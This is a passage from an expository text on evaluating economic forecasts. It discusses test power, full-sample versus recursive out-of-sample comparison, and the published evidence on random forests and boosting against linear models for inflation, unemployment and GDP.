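| 0.95 | 1,220 | 310 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 250 | 62 | 16 |

Two regressions that share most of their predictors may be near the bottom row. A regression and a forest probably have less similar errors, so comparing them takes more forecasts. Autocorrelation further increases the number required. In the earlier Diebold–Mariano example, it multiplied the variance by 1.86, which would turn 1,220 forecasts into about 2,270.

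Starting the evaluation earlier gives more forecasts but worse early fits. Suppose a researcher has 240 observations and one of her models is a regression with ten coefficients. By the kσ²/n approximation, estimating the coefficients adds 10/t to the expected squared error at origin t, in units of the noise variance. The table shows the average of this added error over the scored origins and the smallest gap that would reach a t-statistic of 1.96 if r is 0.95.

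| R | P | Average error added by estimation | Smallest significant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 180 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 120 | 120 | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| 180 | 60 | 4.8% | 15.8% |

If we made a forecast today using all 240 observations, estimation would add only 4.2% to the error. Starting the evaluation early therefore makes the regression look worse than it now is, but if we start late, we can detect only large differences between the models.

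Chi and colleagues tested their unemployment forecasts on outcomes from 2000 to the end of 2024, about 300 months. By the same arithmetic, a squared-error comparison of that length has an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gap. Many studies have far less data. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, forecast the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars one month ahead. They had 113 months, and used 95 for the first fit and 18 for scoring. These are some of their results, in Canadian dollars per US dollar:

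| Model | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 0.0175 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 0.0164 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 0.0195 |

The regression's mean squared error is about 5% lower than the forest's, but the forest has the lower mean absolute error. With 18 forecasts and a correlation of 0.95, a 5% gap has an expected t-statistic of 0.34, so the study can't show which model is better.

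The regression's mean squared error is 55% higher than the random walk's, partly because the sample is short. The longest lag uses up a year of data, which leaves 83 rows for the first fit. The random walk has no coefficients to estimate, but the regression has about 14, and estimating them adds roughly 15% to its expected squared error over the test period.

Yet Agyekum and colleagues conclude that the regression significantly outperformed the random walk, with a Diebold–Mariano statistic of 3.06. Under their definition, a positive statistic means that the random walk had the larger squared errors, which contradicts their RMSEs. The most likely explanation is a reversed sign, in which case the random walk significantly outperformed the regression.

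### Diebold's case for the full sample

Diebold thinks most researchers who compare models should not hold back any data. He and Mariano designed their test for forecasts that come without a model, such as survey answers or market prices. In his 2012 paper, Diebold argues that a researcher who has the models can compare them on every observation, and that the best-known procedures all do so.

His simplest case is a pair of nested regressions with normal errors. The standard F-test compares their sums of squared residuals over the whole sample, and no other test is better at detecting that the extra predictors matter. For models that are not nested or not linear, he turns to Bayesian comparison. The researcher uses all the data to calculate each model's *marginal likelihood*, the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over the parameter values she considered plausible beforehand.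 If she had no initial preference between the models, she picks the one with the higher marginal likelihood.

Diebold recommends information criteria for choosing among many candidate models. For regressions with normal errors, using AIC or BIC is equivalent to multiplying the in-sample mean squared error by a penalty, which is e^(2k/T) for AIC and T^(k/T) for BIC, where k is the number of coefficients and T is the number of observations. With 200 observations, a regression with ten coefficients beats one with two only if its in-sample error is at least 7.7% lower under AIC or 19% lower under BIC. Because the penalty guards against overfitting, the researcher doesn't need a holdout sample for that purpose.

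Choosing the model with the lowest recursive squared error has some theoretical support. Statisticians call this predictive least squares, and in 1992 C. Z. Wei proved that it is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data it picks the true model if that model is among the candidates. But BIC is also consistent, and it requires only one fit per model and discards no observations. AIC has a different property, *efficiency*, meaning that it finds the best approximations when none of the candidates is true. Diebold considers efficiency more relevant because he thinks the true model is never among the candidates.

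Diebold (2017) later highlighted work by Hirano and Wright that identifies exactly why choosing a model by pseudo-out-of-sample error is inefficient. Hirano and Wright also found that bagging, which averages results over random resamples of the data, can remove much of the inefficiency.

Diebold's other objection is that a holdout sample lets the researcher also search over the date of the first forecast. He considers recursive forecasts useful for studying particular episodes, such as how two models performed in different recessions, provided the researcher uses the data vintages available at the time.

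### Evidence on statistical power

Economists often find that a predictor is significant in the full sample but doesn't improve recursive forecasts. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that the recursive test may have missed a real relationship, whereas the usual conclusion is that the full-sample result was spurious.

They point out that in-sample and out-of-sample tests both have the correct false rejection rate if the researcher uses the right critical values and tests only one model. An F-test already allows for the better fit that useless predictors produce. Both kinds of test become unreliable if she tries many predictors and reports the best. A recursive evaluation doesn't prevent this, because she can look at every model's score after the loop finishes and then try another predictor.

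Inoue and Kilian then compared the tests' power in large-sample simulations with one persistent predictor and a first estimation sample of 30% to 70% of the data. In every case, the full-sample t-test and F-test detected the relationship more often than the four out-of-sample tests did. When they added a useless second predictor and adjusted the critical values for choosing between the two, the one-sided t-test still always had the most power. The F-test had more power than the recursive tests in some settings but less in others. The t-test can also use a direction implied by theory, for example that an overvalued currency should fall.

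The published version, Inoue and Kilian (2005), also rejects unmodelled structural change as an explanation for the usual pattern. Full-sample tests can be better at detecting a predictor that worked for only part of the sample. This helps in deciding whether a relationship ever existed, but a predictor that has stopped working is of little use to a forecaster.

Ten years later, Hansen and Timmermann worked out what a recursive comparison of nested regressions measures. Take the smaller model's squared errors minus the larger model's, add them up over the P forecasts and divide by the error variance. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, prove that in large samples this is equivalent to

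W(T) − W(R) + q log(R/T).

Here q is the number of extra coefficients, and W(n) is the Wald statistic, calculated from the first n observations, for testing whether they are all zero. With one extra coefficient, W is the square of that coefficient's t-statistic. This version of the formula is for one-step forecasts with a constant error variance. In other cases, a different constant replaces q.

Suppose the extra predictor has a t-statistic of 3.00 in the full sample and 2.12 in the first half, as a steady relationship would typically produce. If the forecasts start halfway through, the recursive statistic is 9.0 − 4.5 − 0.7 = 3.8. A full-sample test would use the whole squared t-statistic of 9.0, but the recursive comparison subtracts the 4.5 from the first half. It also subtracts 0.7 for estimation error, because each origin t adds about q/t to the larger model's expected error, and these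 amounts add up to q log(T/R).

The approximation is good even in modest samples. In simulations with 200 observations, the correlation between the formula and the actual recursive statistic ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. Hansen and Timmermann also show that the test loses power when forecasting starts later in the sample. Starting three-quarters of the way through instead of one quarter reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data. In a blog post, Diebold took the theorem as confirmation that, at least in the settings it covers, out-of-sample comparison loses a lot of power and has no extra benefit.

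The theorem covers linear regressions and West's hypothesis. Hansen and Timmermann note that a full-sample Wald test doesn't show which model forecasts better when the coefficients are estimated.

### What a holdout sample protects against

In *Comment*, a 2015 reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann defended out-of-sample tests as protection against *data mining*, which here means trying many models and reporting the best. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and fitted regressions with k useless predictors. On average, in units of the noise variance, such a regression lowers the sum of squared errors by k within the sample, but raises it by k if the coefficients come from a separate sample.

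For four predictors, Hansen and Timmermann define success as a reduction of at least 9.49, which a single regression achieves in-sample 5% of the time. To have the same 5% chance out of sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 sets of four from a pool of 20 candidate predictors. In-sample, searching a pool of 25 predictors succeeds more than 70% of the time. They conclude that a complex model's out-of-sample success is much harder to dismiss as the product of a search than its in-sample success.

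The simulation is simpler than a recursive evaluation because the researcher estimates each model only once, on a separate sample of the same size. It also compares the holdout with raw in-sample fit, which Diebold does not recommend. Hansen and Timmermann mention that AIC's penalty comes from the average gap of 2k between the two results. Subtracting that penalty, which is 8 for four predictors, cuts a single regression's chance of reaching 9.49 in-sample from 5% to about 0.2%. A researcher can therefore get much of a holdout's protection without holding back data, although searching over thousands of models would weaken it.

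The Clark–West adjustment also weakens the protection, because it removes the larger model's disadvantage. A researcher who uses it can't also claim that the larger model succeeded despite that disadvantage.

Hansen and Timmermann agree with Diebold that recursive forecasts are useful for finding when a method worked or failed. They recommend reporting full-sample and out-of-sample results together. If a model forecasts well but fits the full sample poorly, its forecasting record is more likely to be due to luck.

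### Searching over the start date

There is no accepted rule for when the forecasts should begin. Some researchers use the first 20 years of data for estimation, while others keep the last 10 or 20 years for scoring. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) calculated that if a researcher tries every start date from 10% to 90% of the way through the sample and reports the most favourable result, a test with a nominal 5% error rate finds a significant improvement from one useless extra predictor 15% of the time. In their later comment, they say the rate can more than quadruple, and it grows with the number of extra predictors.

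False successes are most common when the forecasts start late. Even searching only the start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample raises the rate of false successes above 10%. Tests are more likely to detect real predictability when the forecasts start early, because there are more forecasts to evaluate. A significant result from a short test period at the end of the sample is therefore especially suspect.

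Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, propose a test that accounts for the search over R. The researcher calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic for every R from 15% to 85% of the sample and takes the largest absolute value. For two non-nested models, the 5% critical value for this maximum is 2.754 instead of 1.96. The researcher can instead average the absolute values and compare the result with 1.739, to avoid relying on a single date.

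In their simulations with 200 observations, searching all the window sizes without this correction gave false rejection rates of 17.5% to 25.3%. Trying only five sizes still gave more than 13%. The corrected test for non-nested models rejected somewhat too rarely, especially at longer horizons.

Correcting for a search over window sizes doesn't always weaken the evidence. Rossi and Inoue used rolling windows to re-examine models that forecast exchange rates from interest rates and other fundamentals. With the 120-month window of an earlier study, a model based on interest rates significantly beat the random walk for Canada and Italy. When they considered all window sizes, the evidence for the economic models was much stronger, even with the higher critical values that correct for the search, mainly because these models forecast better with short windows.

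With an expanding window, searching over start dates needs no extra fitting, because the forecast made at a given origin is the same whatever the first origin was. The researcher can run the loop once from the earliest feasible date, then drop early forecasts to see the effect of a later start. Plotting the relative RMSE against the start date shows whether the ranking depends on that date. With a rolling window, changing R also changes the window length, so every model needs refitting.

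### The equity-premium dispute

The longest-running argument over these issues is about the equity premium, the return on stocks above that on safe assets such as Treasury bills. By the early 2000s, many studies had reported that dividend yields, interest rates and similar variables predicted it. In 2008 Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested the best-known predictors recursively against the historical mean. Most forecast worse than the mean, particularly in the three decades after the oil shock of 1973–75, and many were no longer significant in the full sample either. Hansen and Timmermann note that Welch and Goyal acknowledged it was unclear how to choose the estimation and evaluation periods. For some predictors, the conclusion depends on that choice.

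John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in the same journal issue that investors would not have used such unrestricted regressions. They set a coefficient to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory, and set any negative forecast of the premium to zero. With these restrictions, most of the predictors beat the historical mean, though their monthly out-of-sample R² was usually below 1%.

Such a small gain can still be valuable. Campbell and Thompson suggest comparing R² with the square of the Sharpe ratio, which is the average premium divided by its standard deviation. If the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.11, its square is about 1.2%. For an investor who adjusts her holdings optimally, an R² of 0.5% would then raise the expected excess return by about 40%.

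A gain of that size is also hard to detect by comparing squared errors. The two forecasts differ so little that their errors have a correlation of 0.9975. Even if the researcher knew the true coefficients, she would need about 3,070 months, or 256 years, for an expected Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.96. A full-sample t-test on the predictor would need about 770 months, or 64 years.

John Cochrane, also in 2008, argued that recursive forecasts should be expected to do poorly even if the premium is predictable, because a few decades of data are too few to estimate the coefficients well. The Wald formula supports his argument. If a real predictor has an expected t-statistic of 2 in the full sample and the forecasts start a quarter of the way through, they will still have a higher squared error than the historical mean almost 40% of the time. Welch and Goyal's results are therefore weak evidence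 that the premium is unpredictable, but much better evidence that an investor would have gained little from these regressions at the time. Cochrane accepted the results as a warning about trading on such forecasts.

Goyal and Welch revisited the question with Athanasse Zafirov, using data through 2021 and adding 29 predictors from papers published since their first study. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer significant even in the full sample, and half of the others forecast poorly out of sample. Low power can't fully explain these results, because many of the predictors also failed the more powerful full-sample test. Some of the original findings probably came from searching the data, or from relationships that later disappeared.

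Diebold cites work by Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, who used recursive forecasts to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. A single full-sample statistic would have hidden this difference.

### Full-sample methods for trees

Diebold's alternative works well for choosing between regressions, but most of it can't be used with a forest. An F-test needs nested linear models, and AIC and BIC have no reliable version for forests. Hansen and Timmermann's theorem doesn't apply either, because a forest has no coefficients for a Wald statistic to test. Inoue and Kilian derive critical values for searches, but only for linear models, and they point out that a researcher who allows nonlinear models can build infinitely many from the same predictors.

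Bayesian versions of tree models do have a marginal likelihood, though it is hard to calculate for a sum of hundreds of trees. The marginal likelihood also has a close connection to recursive evaluation. By the rules of probability, the probability of the whole sample is a product of one-step forecasts:

p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Diebold's Bayesian comparison is equivalent to a recursive evaluation that starts at the first observation and scores each model on the probability it gave to each outcome. It can score every outcome because the prior supplies a forecast before there are any observations. An ordinary forest can't forecast until it has data to fit, so the researcher has to leave the first R outcomes unscored.

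Cross-validation avoids this loss where its conditions hold. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) uses it for short series, predicting each year with a model fitted to all the other years. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes another option, repeated holdout, in which the researcher draws several split points at random and averages the results. The ranking then does not depend on a single date, but each fit still uses only part of the data.

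A researcher comparing regressions with a forest can choose the regression's predictors and lags by AIC at each origin, using all the data then available, and keep the recursive score for comparing that regression with the forest. She then has fewer models to compare on the small number of scored forecasts. If the forest has the lower error and seems to rely on a particular interaction, she can add that interaction to the regression and test it on the full sample. The ordinary critical value would be too low, however, because the forest found the interaction by searching the same data.

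An early start is also riskier with a forest than with a small regression. Hansen and Timmermann found that starting early gives the most power, but their result is for least squares, and a forest fitted to 40 rows may forecast badly for reasons that no longer apply with 400. If the forest loses only when the average includes the first few years of forecasts, the researcher can test whether small samples caused the loss by refitting the forest at later origins using only the latest 40 rows. If its errors rise to their early level, the small sample is the likely cause, and the forest's later record is a better guide to how it would forecast today.

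## What comparisons of linear and tree-based models have found

An early large comparison, Stock and Watson's 1998 *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series*, tested 49 methods at three horizons on data for 1959–1996. The most accurate single method was a simple linear model, an autoregression with a unit-root pretest. The pretest checks whether a series drifts without returning to an average. If it does, the researcher models its changes rather than its level. Neural networks and smooth-transition autoregressions, whose coefficients shift gradually between two sets of values, were less accurate. Combining the autoregression's forecasts with those of other methods was more accurate than using the autoregression alone.

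This ranking is based on 215 series, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the methods used trees, and each forecast a series only from its own past values, so the result is weak evidence about a random forest that can also use a hundred other predictors.

### Isolating the effect of nonlinearity

A random forest with a hundred predictors uses more data than an autoregression, is tuned differently and is more flexible, so a lower error could come from any of these differences. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019) separated their effects by comparing models that differ in one respect at a time. They forecast US industrial production, unemployment, consumer price inflation, housing starts and the term spread 1, 3, 9, 12 and 24 months ahead, using 134 monthly series that begin in 1960. They estimated the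 models on an expanding window, re-tuned them every two years, and scored the forecasts over 456 months, from January 1980 to December 2017.

They started from two linear models, an autoregression and a factor regression, which adds a few factors estimated from the whole dataset. They then changed one feature at a time:

- **Nonlinearity.** They kept the same inputs but replaced the linear equation with a random forest or a kernel ridge regression. The latter fits a smooth curve, and past dates influence its forecast more if their predictors resemble today's.
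- **Regularization.** They replaced the factor regression with ridge, lasso and similar penalised regressions.
- **Tuning.** They chose the settings of the same model by AIC, BIC, five-fold cross-validation, or time-ordered validation on the last 25% of the training data.
- **Loss function.** They fitted otherwise similar models with a loss that ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size.

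To measure each effect, they gave every forecast its own pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − e² / (variance of the outcome over the test period),

and regressed these values on an indicator for the feature, with a separate constant for each combination of target, horizon and date. The constants absorb how hard each outcome was to forecast. The coefficient on the indicator is then the average difference in R² between matched models. With two models and one target, testing this coefficient amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test.

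Nonlinearity mattered most, raising R² in almost all of the 25 combinations of target and horizon, by up to 23 percentage points. If a linear model had an R² of 0.20, a 23-point gain would cut its RMSE by about 16%. The table shows RMSEs relative to an autoregression, first for the factor regression and then for a forest with the same kind of inputs. Both use five-fold cross-validation.

| Target | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
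| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.940 / 0.953 | 0.977 / 1.016 | 1.013 / 0.957 | 0.982 / 0.924 | 0.912 / 0.890 |
| Unemployment | 0.935 / 0.932 | 0.895 / 0.897 | 0.929 / 0.873 | 0.930 / 0.854 | 0.915 / 0.785 |
| Inflation | 0.941 / 0.936 | 0.990 / 0.907 | 1.028 / 0.854 | 0.873 / 0.868 | 0.858 / 0.909 |

One month ahead, the forest and the linear model have nearly the same error. At horizons of nine months or longer, the forest has lower error in every case except inflation two years ahead.

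The forest forecast less well without the extra predictors. Given only the target's own past values, it improved forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened those of the other three targets. Kernel ridge regression improved all five with the same inputs. The relationship between a target and its past values is often close to linear, and the smooth curve fitted by kernel ridge regression can follow a straight line more easily than the forest's step function can.

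The other features had smaller or negative effects. None of the penalised regressions beat the factor regression on average, and methods that dropped most of the predictors lowered R² by as much as 20 points. The alternative loss function usually made forecasts worse. Time-ordered validation lowered R² by 1.3 to 1.4 points compared with BIC, while five-fold cross-validation was about as good as BIC. Time-ordered validation did worse mainly in recessions, probably because its settings were tuned on the expansion just before. The drawback of tuning on so short a period outweighed any benefit from using recent data, which may be more relevant when relationships drift.

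The design supports the main conclusion better than an ordinary model comparison would. But a forest also averages hundreds of trees, which stabilises its forecasts, so its gain over least squares may not come from nonlinearity alone. Kernel ridge regression isolates the effect of nonlinearity better, because its linear counterpart has the same kind of penalty. For unemployment a year ahead, the relative RMSE is 0.817 for the kernel version and 0.931 for the linear one, so most of the gain seems to come from nonlinearity.

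The long-horizon results rest on limited evidence because the outcomes overlap, and the 456-month test period contains only 38 separate years, or 19 separate two-year periods. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apparently used a single dataset from after 2017, which would have given every model the benefit of later revisions. When they repeated the exercise for Canada, nonlinearity again improved the forecasts, but by less.

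They also examined when nonlinear models help most, using conditions known at the forecast origin. At horizons of nine months or more, a one-standard-deviation rise in a measure of economic uncertainty added 18 points to the nonlinear models' gain in R². In the last 20 years of the sample it added only 10, while the effect of tight financial conditions rose from 7 points to 20. A forecaster who chose between models using the earlier pattern would have given too much weight to uncertainty.

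### Forests and inflation

Random forests have their strongest reputation in forecasting inflation. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, found that a random forest beat every other model they tried on US data. They credit both the way a forest selects variables and possible nonlinear relationships between inflation and past economic conditions.

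The previous study's results are partly consistent with this. Its forests forecast inflation significantly more accurately than an autoregression 3, 9 and 12 months ahead, but the most accurate model at those horizons was a kernel ridge regression that used only past inflation. Its relative RMSE a year ahead was 0.827, compared with 0.868 for the forest in the table. The gain from nonlinearity therefore didn't depend on a large dataset.

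Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, first reproduced the main results of Medeiros and colleagues. This checked the calculations, but because it used the same months, it couldn't show whether the forest's lead would last. They then added data from January 2016 to October 2022, more models, and two more countries. Other methods were competitive with the forest and often more accurate. The forest did poorly during the pandemic and the high inflation of 2020–2022. Some boosting methods forecast better in that period, as did a stochastic volatility model, which lets the typical size of shocks change over time.

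*Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) reports that Naghi and colleagues found the forest's lead carried over to British inflation but much less to Canadian inflation.

Berben and colleagues compared models for the Netherlands from 2010 to 2023. They forecast headline inflation and three of its components up to 12 months ahead, using 532 potential predictors and an 18-year rolling window. Ridge regression did best overall. Forests did not consistently beat linear models, and adding nonlinearity brought little or no improvement. As in the US study, machine learning helped more at horizons of 6 to 12 months than at shorter ones, but a linear model was enough to get this benefit.

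The Dutch result shows that a forest's success on US inflation is a poor reason to assume it will outperform linear models elsewhere. It doesn't refute the US result, however. The Dutch forest had a window of only 216 months to learn from, far less than the US data going back to 1960, and its test period included a rise in headline inflation to 17.1%.

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) compares a type of random forest with ARIMA, Bayesian vector autoregressions and a factor model on US and euro-area inflation, all with expanding windows. The forest improved on the others at longer horizons. The paper attributes this to the forest's use of longer lags of inflation, which a linear regression could also have used. The comparison did not include such a regression, so the result supports using longer lags as much as it supports using trees.

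### Trees in the Covid recession

Marcellino, Stevanovic and Goulet Coulombe (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, forecast 12 UK series one to three months ahead using 112 British and 19 American indicators. They re-estimated and re-tuned the models every month on an expanding window. Their data started in 1998 and their forecasts in January 2008, so the first fits used only ten years of data.

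In the Covid months, total hours worked fell and then rebounded further than they ever had in the training data. Ordinary forests and boosted trees could not forecast such values. One month ahead, only four models beat the autoregression in those months, with mean squared errors between 0.69 and 0.78 times the autoregression's. All four were *macroeconomic random forests*, which fit a small linear regression in each final group of a tree, where an ordinary tree takes an average. The other nonlinear models had errors between 1.05 and 1.5 times the autoregression's, and most linear models did worse than that.

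The ability to extrapolate can't be the whole explanation, because neural networks and penalised regressions can also extrapolate and did badly. Marcellino and colleagues point to the linear part of the four successful models, which includes recent values of the series and lets their influence change in a recession. Extrapolation was also risky. In three-month-ahead forecasts over the full test period, the same four models had mean squared errors 1.4 to 4.6 times the autoregression's, compared with 1.03 times for an ordinary forest.

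Failing to extrapolate probably helped tree-based models on the housing component of the retail price index, because averaging past outcomes limits how extreme a wrong forecast can be. The only earlier recession in the data was that of 2008–09, when housing prices and economic activity fell together, so models with many predictors forecast another fall in 2020 that didn't come. One month ahead, the mean squared error was 59 times the autoregression's for ridge regression, 10 times for the forest and 1.4 times for boosted trees.

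These cases illustrate how models fail, but nine to eleven months are too few to rank 20 models. Marcellino and colleagues also chose which models to examine closely based on their accuracy in those same months. Their tables contain errors. For half of the targets, the Covid-month figures are identical to those for 2011–2021, and the significance marks for the shorter periods appear to be copied from the full sample.

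### How a few extreme months change the ranking

RMSE squares each error, so extreme months have a large influence on it. An error ten times the usual size counts as much as 100 ordinary errors, compared with ten in a mean absolute error. The British unemployment forecasts show how this affects a ranking of models. The table gives their mean squared errors relative to the autoregression at horizons of one, two and three months.

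| Model | January 2008 to September 2020 | 2011–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge regression | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.03 |

The forest forecasts best at every horizon over the full period, but ridge regression does at every horizon in the calmer years, which exclude 45 of the 153 months. Extreme months matter even more for hours worked. The simplest of the four macroeconomic forests had a ratio of 0.79 one month ahead over the full period but 1.04 in 2011–2019, so its whole advantage came from outside the calm years.

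Which column's ranking to use depends on the purpose. A central bank that worries most about missing a recession may prefer the first, but that column depends on how the models handled two very unusual recessions. A researcher can report both columns and repeat the comparison with absolute errors. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used absolute errors in their US study, they found the same pattern of effects. They also found that nonlinearity helped more in expansions than in recessions, so a few extreme months probably don't explain their results.

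Scoring recessions separately creates another problem if the researcher identifies them from the outcome being forecast. Suppose growth is −3% in recessions and 2% otherwise. Someone who always forecasts −3% will be exactly right in every recession, even though the forecasts are useless. Lerch and co-authors (2017) call this the forecaster's dilemma. Grouping forecasts by something known when they were made, such as the uncertainty measure above, avoids the problem because a forecaster could have used that information.

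Extreme months can also make relative RMSE misleading. If the benchmark autoregression forecasts very badly after a shock, almost any other model has a low relative RMSE, even if its own forecasts are poor.

### Adding straight lines to boosted trees

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) tests one explanation for why trees often lose to autoregressions, which is that much of what is predictable in an economic series is close to linear, and trees use up scarce data approximating a line with steps. The paper proposes a modified version of LightGBM. At each step, it fits both a small tree and a straight line in one predictor to the remaining errors, then keeps whichever does better on observations set aside for that step.

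The evaluation covers six quarterly US series one, two and four quarters ahead, with an expanding window and new fits every two years. It scores 51 quarters before Covid, from 2007 to 2019, and then 13 or 17 quarters ending in early 2025, depending on the series. The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags. These are some of the relative RMSEs, before and after Covid:

| Target and horizon | Random forest | LightGBM | LGB+ |
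| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.86 / 1.43 | 0.86 / 1.51 | 0.67 / 1.39 |
| Industrial production, 1 quarter | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.01 / 1.28 | 1.01 / 0.97 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 0.83 / 1.16 | 1.01 / 1.16 | 0.91 / 1.02 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.02 / 0.88 | 1.04 / 0.61 |

Before Covid, the forest beat the autoregression in 12 of the 18 combinations of target and horizon, and LightGBM beat it in 6. Afterwards, the forest did so in 5 and LightGBM in 3. The forest's inflation results show clear gains before the pandemic and losses after it, the same pattern that Naghi and colleagues found.

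The large improvement for GDP growth four quarters ahead is probably due to a problem with the benchmark, an autoregression. After Covid, all eight alternatives in the summary table, including a survey of professional forecasters, had lower errors than the autoregression at this horizon, some by almost half. The ranking among the eight is also very uncertain because it is based on 13 overlapping forecasts.

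The linear steps helped most at the shortest horizon, as the explanation predicts. For example, new claims for unemployment benefit lead measured unemployment almost mechanically, and LGB+ used them mainly through its linear part. Goulet Coulombe writes that the hybrids consistently outperformed plain LightGBM before Covid, but the table supports this only for forecasts one quarter ahead, where LGB+ was never less accurate than plain LightGBM. Four quarters ahead, LGB+ was less accurate for all six targets.

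After 2022, the linear part of LGB+ made forecasts worse for several series. Indicators that had fallen before earlier recessions fell again when interest rates rose, but no recession followed. Plain LightGBM also reacted to these signals, and it forecast an even larger jump in unemployment than LGB+ did.

### Why the verdicts differ

The forecast horizon explains some of the disagreement. Over a month or a quarter, the latest values of a series and a few closely related indicators hold most of the useful information, and a linear model can use them efficiently. Over a year that information fades, so interactions among other predictors can matter more. As noted earlier, Chi and colleagues found that shrinkage mattered more than nonlinearity when forecasting unemployment one month ahead. The forest and the factor regression are also almost tied for that target and horizon in the US table above.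 Agyekum and Obese found that boosting stood out at 6 and 12 months but had no significant advantage at 3, though possible leakage in their training rows weakens this evidence.

The choice of predictors also affects which models forecast best. In a 2021 comparison of forecasts of US GDP growth, Chu and Qureshi tested the same methods with 224 predictors and with nine strong ones, using a rolling window and horizons of one to four quarters. Forests and boosting tended to do better with the large set at the shorter horizons. With the nine strong predictors, ordinary least squares could beat them one quarter ahead, while forests did better at longer horizons. When Chu and Qureshi added a monthly index of business conditions, a small regression that combined monthly and quarterly data gave the best long-horizon forecasts. They describe the nine predictors as moving strongly with GDP growth. If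 they judged this on the full sample, the small models benefited from data that would not have been available at the time of the forecasts.

Models look better against a weak benchmark. In the US study, a forest's RMSE for unemployment three months ahead is 10% lower than an autoregression's, but a linear factor regression does just as well, so the gain doesn't show an advantage for trees. Berben and colleagues chose a stronger benchmark by testing several simple ones and keeping the random walk with drift, which had the lowest error most often. Their models could not consistently beat the Dutch central bank's own forecasts of headline inflation. They cite another Dutch study in which many machine-learning models significantly beat an autoregression for inflation. These results are compatible, since a model can beat an autoregression and still be less accurate than a central bank's forecasts.

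The choice of test period can help or hurt tree-based models. In the US, the forest's inflation forecasts deteriorated after 2020. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), all the models did well before the pandemic, and forests and XGBoost beat the lasso after it. Berben and colleagues describe a separate Indian study in which a forest was much more accurate than ARIMA only if the sample included the pandemic. *Inflation in Croatia* compared ten models with four sets of predictors before and after March 2020 and found that none was best throughout, although tree-based models did better under specific conditions. A ranking based on only one of these periods or countries could therefore be reversed in another.
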